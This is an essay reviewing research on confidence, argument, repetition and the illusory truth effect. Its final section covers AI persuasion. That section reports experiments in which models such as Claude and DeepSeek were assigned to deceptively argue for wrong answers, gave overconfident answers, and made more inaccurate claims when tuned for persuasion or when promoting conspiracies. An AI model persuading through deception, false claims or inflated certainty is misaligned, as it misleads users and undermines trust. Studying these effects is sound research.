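Confidence was only part of the reason that discussion pushed pairs towards the popular answer. When partners disagreed, they adopted the more confident partner's answer 58% of the time for the lines and 65% for geography, where chance would give 50%. Both figures are far below the 86% in the shapes experiment by Pulford and colleagues, who had given one partner much better information. When people who know about equally little disagree, a small difference in confidence seems to give the surer one only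 a modest advantage. Koriat suggests that the arguments may also have contributed, since partners drawing on the same misleading clues would find more to say for the wrong answer.

### Arguments against confidence

Some questions have answers that people can demonstrate to each other. One example is the selection task, a logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Only 10% to 20% of people solve the standard version alone, but 70% to 80% solved it in an experiment where they discussed it in small groups. Either the people with the right answer gave better reasons, or they were surer of themselves and the others deferred to them.

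Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), set out to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

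After answering each problem, the student read an earlier participant's argument for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Trouche and colleagues had matched the arguments for length, chosen ones without phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and printed them on paper to remove tone of voice. When students who had given a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched to it in 45% of cases. None of the students with a right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong one.

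That is a large truth advantage, and confidence can't explain it because the design removed confidence altogether. For the same reason, the result doesn't show what would happen if someone made the bad argument confidently and the good one hesitantly.

The later experiments come closer to that. The second used a different puzzle, in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. The people surest of their original answers were as likely to change their minds as the least sure. When adults, and then ten-year-olds, solved problems in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many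 of them could then solve new problems of the same kind alone, which they couldn't have done by deferring to whoever sounded surest.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found a similar difference in larger groups. The counterintuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could argue about it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion seems to help most when people share incentives but disagree.

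Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments had the best possible chance of outweighing confidence. They say that even if arguments did outweigh confidence on these problems, that wouldn't show that they also do so on less clear-cut ones. Even on easy mathematics, the evidence is mixed. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues describe, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

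Koriat accepts that a sound argument can change people's minds, but points out that the person with the answer must understand it and be able and willing to explain it, and that the others must know enough to follow. The problems used by Trouche and colleagues met these conditions because each contained everything needed to check the answer, for example by adding $1.05 to 5 cents. Listeners have no way to check judgments of size, statements about distant cities or most other obscure facts during the conversation. Without a map, a person who knows that Lima is east of Miami can do little more than say so confidently.

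A decisive argument can't help a group if nobody makes it. Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Aramovich and Larson found that people tended not to speak up when they were the only one with the right answer and weren't very sure of it.

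## Does careful thought protect against these cues?

People might guard against a misleading cue by thinking about a claim when they first see it, by thinking about it when they later judge it, or by already knowing the answer. Researchers have tested these defences mainly against repetition. If people judge a claim's truth when they first see it, most of the effect of repetition disappears for a day or two, but a warning or extra time when they judge it later seems to do very little.

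### Judging a claim when it first appears

In most experiments, people first encounter the statements while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In some, they rate each statement's truth straight away. In their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues found that the average effect of repetition was 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after people simply read or listened, but only 0.10 after people had judged the statements' truth (95% interval −0.03 to 0.23, from 78 effects). The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the studies.

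Bell and colleagues found the same pattern with their statements about invented brands. Repetition raised belief in their first experiment, where people only read the statements. In a second experiment, 519 other people rated each statement's truth as they first read it, and later rated repeated statements about as true as new ones. Bell and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments, but they recruited both groups from the same panel and changed nothing else about the procedure.

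Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement store their verdict with it and sometimes recall that verdict later instead of relying on how familiar the statement feels. In line with this, people who had judged the advertisements when they first saw them still trusted them slightly less in the test. But they may also have remembered choosing "more likely false" and chosen it again to be consistent, whatever they now believed.

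Both explanations depend on memory, and the protection fades over time. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the illusory truth effect returned when the test came a week later. Ye and colleagues say the protection lasts up to about two days.

It is less clear whether early judgment helps people tell true claims from false ones. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) reports Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh's finding that early judgment may protect people only from false claims they know enough to reject. That would improve discernment, because true claims would keep their boost from repetition and those false claims would lose it. But participants in the experiments by Bell and colleagues could not have known anything about an invented brand, and the boost still disappeared. In that case, early judgment removed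 a bias towards familiar claims without helping anyone tell which claims were true.

### Thinking about it later

Outside the laboratory, people often don't ask whether a claim is true until they need to act on it. Someone might glance at a post about a vitamin supplement and not think about it again until they see the bottle in a shop a week later. By then the claim is already familiar, so careful thought can protect them only if it can undo the effect of that familiarity.

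Extra time doesn't clearly help. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 when people had up to five seconds to judge each statement, 0.37 when they went at their own pace, and 0.27 when they had a fixed time of more than five seconds. These differences weren't significant. The last figure comes from only 19 effects and has an interval from −0.02 to 0.56, so longer thought could still help somewhat.

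Extra time during the exposure phase may even strengthen the effect of repetition. The average effect was 0.48 when people saw each statement for more than five seconds and 0.39 when they saw it for less. The difference was significant in Ye and colleagues' main analysis but not in all of their checks. Perhaps seeing a statement for longer makes it more familiar without leading people to question it.

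Jalbert and colleagues had people read 36 trivia claims, half of them false, such as "Biking is the first event in a triathlon", and later judge these claims along with 36 new ones. They warned some people before the first reading that some or half of the claims were false, warned others only before the test, and gave the rest no warning. The table shows how much more often people accepted repeated claims than new ones, in percentage points.

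| | No warning | Warning only before the test | Warning before first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 students, tested after 3 to 6 days | 19 | – | 9 |
| 282 people online, tested after 20 minutes | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| 404 people online, tested after 20 minutes | – | 27 | 11 |

The early warning cut the effect of repetition by more than half, while the late one did not reduce it. In the two online experiments, people who got the early warning also got it again before the test. The reduction was still present after three to six days, which is longer than the protection from early truth ratings lasted in Ye and colleagues' work. No one has compared the two methods directly over that period, so the difference may come from the materials.

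Jalbert and colleagues think people normally presume that what they read is true, and that an early warning makes them consider alternatives. A warned reader who sees the claim that a triathlon starts with biking may wonder whether it starts with swimming, and may think of swimming again when the claim is repeated. The warning hardly changed people's ratings of new claims, so it didn't simply make them more cautious.

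However, the early warning didn't improve discernment, because it reduced belief in repeated true claims about as much as in repeated false ones. That is harmless in an experiment where half the claims are false, but someone who got such a warning before reading a mostly accurate newspaper would lose more true beliefs than false ones.

The meta-analysis seems to contradict these results. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 in studies with an early warning and 0.44 in studies without one, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. For warnings before the test, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one. They suggest that an early warning adds little when people are already rating the truth of each claim, as they were in many of these studies. The participants in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments just read the claims, so the warning may have been their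 only reason to think about truth.

The experiments by Jalbert and colleagues are better evidence on what a warning does to passive readers, because participants were randomly assigned to receive one. They also raise a problem for the average of 0.37. Of the 204 effects for which Ye and colleagues could determine whether participants were warned early, 163 came from studies that gave an early warning. Few people get such a warning when they open a newspaper or a social media app, so repetition may have a stronger effect there than in a typical experiment.

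A late warning can work if it is detailed enough. Jalbert and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which explaining the illusory truth effect just before the test, with instructions on how to avoid it, reduced the effect, but a general warning did not.

People may find it easier to correct for how a claim looks or sounds than for how often they have heard it. Rhyming sayings had less of an advantage when people were warned about the sayings' form, and Jalbert and colleagues report that stressing accuracy during the test reduces the effect of clear print more than the effect of repetition. The best correction for a speaker's confidence is feedback about how often the speaker is right, which listeners can't get just by thinking harder.

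### Labels, sources and corrections

A veracity cue gives people information about the truth of a particular claim, whereas a general warning leaves them to work out which claims are false. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 when statements had no cue during the exposure phase. When a cue marked the statements as false, the average was −0.18 (interval −0.33 to −0.03, from 40 effects), so people later rated them as less true than new statements.

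The kind of cue seems to matter, though some kinds have hardly any studies behind them.

| Cue that a statement is false | Estimate | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source, such as a voice that always gives false statements | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
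| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Simple label | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

Ye and colleagues describe simple labels as having no reliable effect. Their paper doesn't make clear whether the estimates for each type of cue measure how much of the illusory truth effect remains or how much the cue changes it. The estimates are mostly much lower than the overall −0.18, which suggests that they measure the change. If so, labels barely changed the effect. If the estimates instead measure what remains, labels cancelled it.

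The wording of a label may also matter. Ye and colleagues cite research in which labeling a headline as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact, while labeling it "false" eliminated the effect. Five effects in total are too few to show how well labels work in general.

These cues give readers information they lacked, so they can improve discernment in a way that Jalbert and colleagues' warnings didn't, but only if whoever supplies them is usually right. A cue that wrongly marks a true claim as false could reduce belief in it just as effectively.

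### When people already know the answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in claims that contradicted what people knew. They called this knowledge neglect. Their experiments repeated claims about well-known and little-known facts, and they identified what people knew from earlier surveys and from a knowledge test at the end of the experiment. For decades, researchers had assumed that repetition would have no effect when people knew the answer, because someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need to rely on familiarity to judge "Lyon is the capital of France".

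They then compared two models of how this could happen. In both, an answer comes from knowledge, from fluency or from a guess. Under the knowledge-first model, a person searches their memory and, with probability K, finds the right answer. If they don't find it, then with probability F they rely on fluency and say "true". Otherwise they guess, saying "true" with probability G. Under the fluency-first model, the person relies on fluency with probability F before searching their memory, so they may say "true" to a claim they could have recognised as false.

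Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, show what this order means for discernment. Subtracting the share of false claims called true from the share of true claims called true gives:

knowledge first: K

fluency first: (1 − F) × K

Repetition increases F. This narrows the gap between how often people judge true and false claims to be true if they use fluency before knowledge, but doesn't change it if they use knowledge first. Suppose people know the answer 60% of the time and say "true" half the time when they guess, and that F is zero for new claims and 20% for repeated ones.

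| | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims called true | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False claims called true | 20% | 24% | 36% |

The models make the same prediction about true claims, since knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true". The important test is claims that people know to be false, because the models' predictions differ there. In Fazio and colleagues' second experiment, the fluency-first model fitted the data and the knowledge-first model didn't.

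Schmidt and Heck point out that this result depended on the questionable assumption that people know as much about false claims as about true ones. A true claim can directly match a fact in memory, but to reject a false one, a person must recall a different fact and notice that the two conflict. When Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data and let knowledge differ between true and false claims, the knowledge-first model fitted well. They estimated that people used their knowledge on 68% of the well-known true claims but only 26% of the well-known false ones.

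This rescues the knowledge-first model because the more often people lack the relevant knowledge, the more repetition can sway them. In the example above, if people recognised only 30% of the false claims, repetition would raise acceptance of false claims by 7 points, from 35% to 42%, even if people consulted their knowledge first. The gain for true claims would still be only 4 points.

Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments in which either most or a minority of the statements were true. They classed statements as known if people in an earlier study had judged them correctly about 89% of the time, and as unknown if accuracy was near 50%. The table shows the share of statements that participants called true, averaged across the six groups.

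| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 77% | 81% |
| Known, false | 21% | 31% |
| Unknown, true | 53% | 61% |
| Unknown, false | 41% | 51% |

Repetition raised acceptance of true and false statements by about the same amount when the statements were unknown, but helped false ones more when they were known. Calculated from these averages, d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.4 for known statements and stayed a little below 0.3 for unknown ones. So where people can tell true statements from false ones, repetition may make them slightly worse at it. Schmidt and Heck conclude that their results support a loss of discernment, but they can't reject the knowledge-first model if people know less about false statements than true ones.

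In *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), Shechter and Klauer first reanalysed seven earlier data sets and found that no model was clearly better once knowledge could differ between true and false claims. They then designed two experiments, with 324 people in total, to separate the models. They also argue that the 2015 study used a low threshold for calling a falsehood well known, because only 60% of an earlier group had to have judged it correctly.

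In Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition raised acceptance of all three, by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations of the within-person difference. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model fitted them badly, even in a version where repetition added less fluency to the obvious falsehoods.

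The effect on obvious falsehoods could still be weaker partly because they sit at the low end of the scale, where the same increase in how true a claim feels changes few answers. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) builds this possibility into a formal model. Neither of the models that Shechter and Klauer compared includes it, so the knowledge-first model may be only the better of two simplified accounts.

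Their second experiment gives weaker support. Before each statement, 126 students in Germany read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. The helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for instance, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't significantly change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though a standard test rejected both models. Repetition had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, although both models predicted the reverse.

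The order of the steps is therefore still unsettled, though the newest experiments tentatively suggest that knowledge comes first. In practice, the order matters much less than whether people know the answer. In Schmidt and Heck's data, people accepted 31% of known falsehoods after repetition, compared with 41% of unknown falsehoods without repetition. Knowledge doesn't fully protect people, but they accepted known falsehoods about 40% less often than unknown ones after repetition, and about half as often without it.

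### Ability, thinking style and payment

There is little evidence that people who think well or enjoy thinking show less of the illusory truth effect, as they should if it came from lazy thinking. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, describe a series of large studies in which De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020) found that the size of the effect was not predicted by people's cognitive ability, their preference for intuition or deliberation, or their need for definite answers. Zajdler and Schnuerch also cite a study in which even professional fact-checkers believed claims more after repetition.

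Stump and colleagues, however, reported that a preference for deliberation and a need for definite answers were both related to the effect, more clearly after ten minutes than after a week. Results for need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, are also inconsistent. In one experiment, people who enjoyed thinking showed a larger effect, but the same researchers didn't find this when they tried again.

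Zajdler and Schnuerch blame much of this inconsistency on unreliable measurement, the problem that Calio and colleagues met when they tested the same people twice. They give a formula for the reliability of a person's score, meaning how well scores from two runs of the same experiment would correlate:

reliability = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2/L)

L is the number of repeated statements each person judges, with an equal number of new ones. γ is how much people truly differ in their susceptibility, divided by how much one person's ratings vary at random from statement to statement. If γ is 0.25 and each person judges 20 statements of each kind, reliability is only 0.38. If cognitive ability had a true correlation of 0.30 with the effect, researchers would then expect to observe about 0.19, even with a perfect measure of ability. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 96 statements of each kind.

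Adding more participants doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the weakened correlation. De keersmaecker and colleagues' results therefore make it unlikely that clever or deliberative people escape the effect altogether, but such people may still be somewhat less susceptible to it.

Attempts to increase motivation have also done little to reduce the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect persisted even when people could earn money for accurate answers. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a motivational cue made no difference even when people had relevant knowledge. Money can encourage people to search their memory more carefully, but that doesn't help with facts they never learned, such as an actor's birthplace.

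### Checking and arguing

In these experiments, thinking carefully usually means spending a few more seconds on a single sentence. Participants can't ask where a claim came from, hear the case against it or take an evening to think it over. Most of the statements are also deliberately obscure, so even an hour of thought might not help a participant judge them.

These restrictions make sense for isolating the effect of repetition, but they make the results a poor guide to what people can do when they have evidence to examine. A good argument changed many minds on the reasoning puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, but nobody has shown whether it would work less well against a wrong answer that people had already read several times.

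The experiments also exclude the most obvious way to check a doubtful claim, which is to look it up. Schmidt and Heck tested people online and discarded every judgment that took longer than 30 seconds, partly because the participant might have looked up the answer. That was sensible for measuring how repetition affects memory and judgment, but it leaves out people who noticed that a claim sounded familiar and went to check it.

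## Do AI persuaders gain from sounding certain and well informed?

An AI language model can write a long, confident message full of facts in seconds. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared such messages with those of human persuaders in an online quiz, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

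The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

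| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader to the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. (Accuracy after truthful persuasion is lower than the share who followed the persuader, so the two measures evidently don't count exactly the same answers.)

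Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for right or wrong answers. Its lead was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points), but people already followed human persuaders to the right answer 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better.

The gap between 88.6% and 45.7% overstates the truth advantage, because people working alone already favoured the right answers. Relative to that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. On the bell-curve scale of signal detection theory, which adjusts for accuracy having less room to rise near 100%, both shifts are about 0.40 standard deviations. For the human persuaders, the shifts are 0.24 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats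 averages over many people and questions as one person's results, but they give little sign that true answers were easier to argue for.

In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. It did significantly better than the first experiment's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers, when 35% of people followed it and 28% followed the humans. That comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because Liu and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments.

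### Words of certainty

Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's lead. They counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers, which are words that express the highest degree, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders did, but fewer hedges and boosters.

They estimated each feature's contribution with mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers. Having Claude rather than a human as a partner raised the density of maximizers by 0.15 units, and each extra unit was associated with 10.4 points more compliance. Maximizers accounted for about 0.15 × 10.4, or 1.5 points, of Claude's lead (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8). In a model with five language features together, their share was 1.4 points out of a total of 7.9, or less than a fifth. Word count had a larger estimated share, 4.8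 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Hedging accounted for none of the lead, because people were no more likely to follow partners who hedged less.

This doesn't prove that words like "completely" persuaded anyone. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the partner, but not the words the partner used. A persuader with a good explanation may be more inclined to write "definitely", and the explanation could be what persuades people. Agreement could also prompt the words, as when a quiz taker agrees with a chatbot and it replies "Absolutely!" Liu and colleagues counted words without looking at how persuaders used them, and warn that maximizers may be a proxy for something they didn't measure.

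Other results also suggest that extreme words don't have a large effect. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The mostly newer models tested in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) beat every group of human persuaders while using fewer maximizers and boosters. They also hedged less, but adjusting for maximizers, boosters and hedges didn't reduce their lead. Extreme words may have helped Claude a little, but AI models can evidently out-persuade people without using more of them than people do.

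Simple wording doesn't explain Claude's lead either. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and the human persuaders about 14, and its sentences were twice as long. Scored on one readability formula, Claude's text was at an American eighth-grade level and the humans' was between third and fourth grade. If easy reading were what persuaded people, the humans should have done better. But readability scores miss much of what makes a text easy to follow, so fluency may still have helped Claude.

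### How the advantage wore off

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. That lead shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead of human persuaders and ended roughly level with them. The human persuaders were about as persuasive at the end as at the start.

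Most of the decline in compliance with Claude came when it argued for wrong answers. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question in those cases, and by a non-significant 0.45 points when it argued for right ones.

One likely cause is that people caught the AI making a bad argument. Liu and colleagues picked out occasions when a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an occasion, overall compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. People who know a lot are more likely to spot a bad argument and are also harder to persuade afterwards, but that should have lowered compliance with the human persuaders too.

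Repetitive style is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues used a later Claude model to count repeated phrasings and rhetorical patterns. The count averaged 5.3 in Claude's conversations, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in the humans'. Readers who keep seeing the same pattern may start to see it as a sales technique. However, longer chats have more room for such patterns, and a tiresome style should have reduced compliance with Claude on right answers too.

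People who don't know the answers have more trouble catching an AI's errors. Jones and colleagues had an AI model argue to students for four wrong answers in a row, then argue about a fifth question they were unsure about. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the model still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, compared with 95% for a model that had been right four times. Without that feedback, the model persuaded 89% after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones. In a later experiment, students had already answered the last question correctly and with great confidence. After four errors, the model talked 21% of students out of the right answer if they had received feedback, and 48% if they had not.

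### Changing how sure the AI sounds

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports an experiment that varied how sure an AI's answers sounded. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each participant did this in English and in one other language.

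When an answer opened with strong certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and the participants seem to have allowed for this, since they relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. An answer can also sound sure without a word like "definitely". Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, with no marker of certainty, even more than on strongly worded ones.

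To estimate the harm, they multiplied these rates by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. They estimated that a strongly worded answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o would be wrong and people would rely on it about 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the estimates were 25% and 55%. These are projections, because participants never saw the answers and the error rates came from different questions. Today's models will also have different error rates.

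In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured people's accuracy directly. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated how likely they were to be right, then could revise both. Before revising, some saw only an AI model's answer, some also saw its stated confidence, and some saw neither.

Seeing the AI's answer, with or without its confidence, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Adding the stated confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. Overconfidence, the amount by which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy, started at about 4 points. It rose by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the AI's confidence. The effects came from answers people had initially been less sure of, where overconfidence rose by 7.0 points with the answer alone and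 by 14.1 with the confidence added. On answers they had been surer of, neither accuracy nor overconfidence changed.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide. The five models that Sun and colleagues tested overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 points, possibly in part because the people whose ratings help train models prefer confident answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

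An explanation's tone can also convey confidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received AI predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. About 70% of the predictions were right. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

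None of the explanations significantly changed how often people decided correctly. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none, and the increase for the mildly persuasive style just missed significance. Reliance tapered off with the extreme style, which also slowed people down. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would rise and accuracy would fall with each step up in persuasiveness, but neither happened. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which helps explain why accuracy didn't improve. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so inflated language may have been less likely to mislead them than it would be outside the laboratory.

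In this experiment, having an explanation mattered more than how forceful it was. Other studies also find that explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 50% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 49% after also reading its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

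Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from an AI assistant. They relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdicts and confidence scores, but not when they saw only search results and extracts from the evidence.

### Packing a conversation with facts

An AI can also seem well informed by making a lot of factual claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people the AI tried to persuade and a comparison group. Political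 opinions often have no agreed right answer, so the study can't measure a truth advantage, but the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

The researchers tried to make the models more persuasive through post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. In the most successful method, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models, but only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

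The developers' own post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. By comparison, ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add an estimated 1.6 points, and tailoring messages to the individual added 0.4.

Models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points), to use stories, or to appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

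But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. On those figures, it made at least twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones when told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using the best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

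The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the effort to persuade, not the reason it worked. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict greater persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

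These results mostly show a correlation between the number of claims and persuasion. A 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to testing whether quantity causes persuasion. In it, AI models shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had paid time to research the issues. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55 and its claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. With these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Because the number of words, the number of claims and the speed all changed together, we can't tell which mattered. In a separate analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

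Newer models may make even more checkable claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made 2.0 per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study, even though both studies used the same persuasion prompt and overlapping issues.

### Evidence or a show of expertise?

A stream of facts might persuade people because it gives them good reasons, or because it makes the speaker seem knowledgeable. Suppose an AI describes a capybara's teeth, skull and feet to argue that it is a rodent. One listener follows the argument because she knows that rodents' front teeth never stop growing. Another follows none of it, but thinks that anyone who knows so much about capybaras is probably right.

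*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best support for the first explanation. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers studied why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, removing possible causes one at a time. The AI remained effective when its replies were half as long, when it sent a single message instead of conversing, and when people knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Its effect shrank substantially only when it had to persuade people without facts or arguments, even though it still told them that the theory was false.

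Bare assertion also did poorly in one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A message that only stated which answer was correct won over 17% of people, compared with 42% for a conversation. Sounding sure is evidently not enough without support. But removing the facts also removes the appearance of expertise, so neither experiment can show which of the two persuaded people. The result for shorter replies is more informative, because people impressed by the sheer amount of text should have been less impressed by half as much.

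Some evidence also supports the second explanation. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. The researchers say their data fit several explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, more claims might raise the chance of hitting on the one that matters to a particular listener, or listeners might take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

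Among people who took part again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. This suggests that the AI did not persuade people mainly by impressing them with its volume of facts.

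If people treat an AI's facts as coming from a neutral expert, telling them that it is trying to persuade them should make it less persuasive. This disclosure reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, but did not substantially reduce it in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Even if facts work as evidence, they favour true claims only when listeners can check them or already know enough to spot the false ones. If an AI invents a study that found pouches on capybaras, a listener who believes the study and reasons carefully from it will conclude that the capybara is a marsupial. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), people rated an AI that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative than one that argued against them. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at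 promoting the theories. False claims may therefore contribute more to persuasion about conspiracy theories than they did in political conversations, where a model can usually find plenty of true facts for either side.

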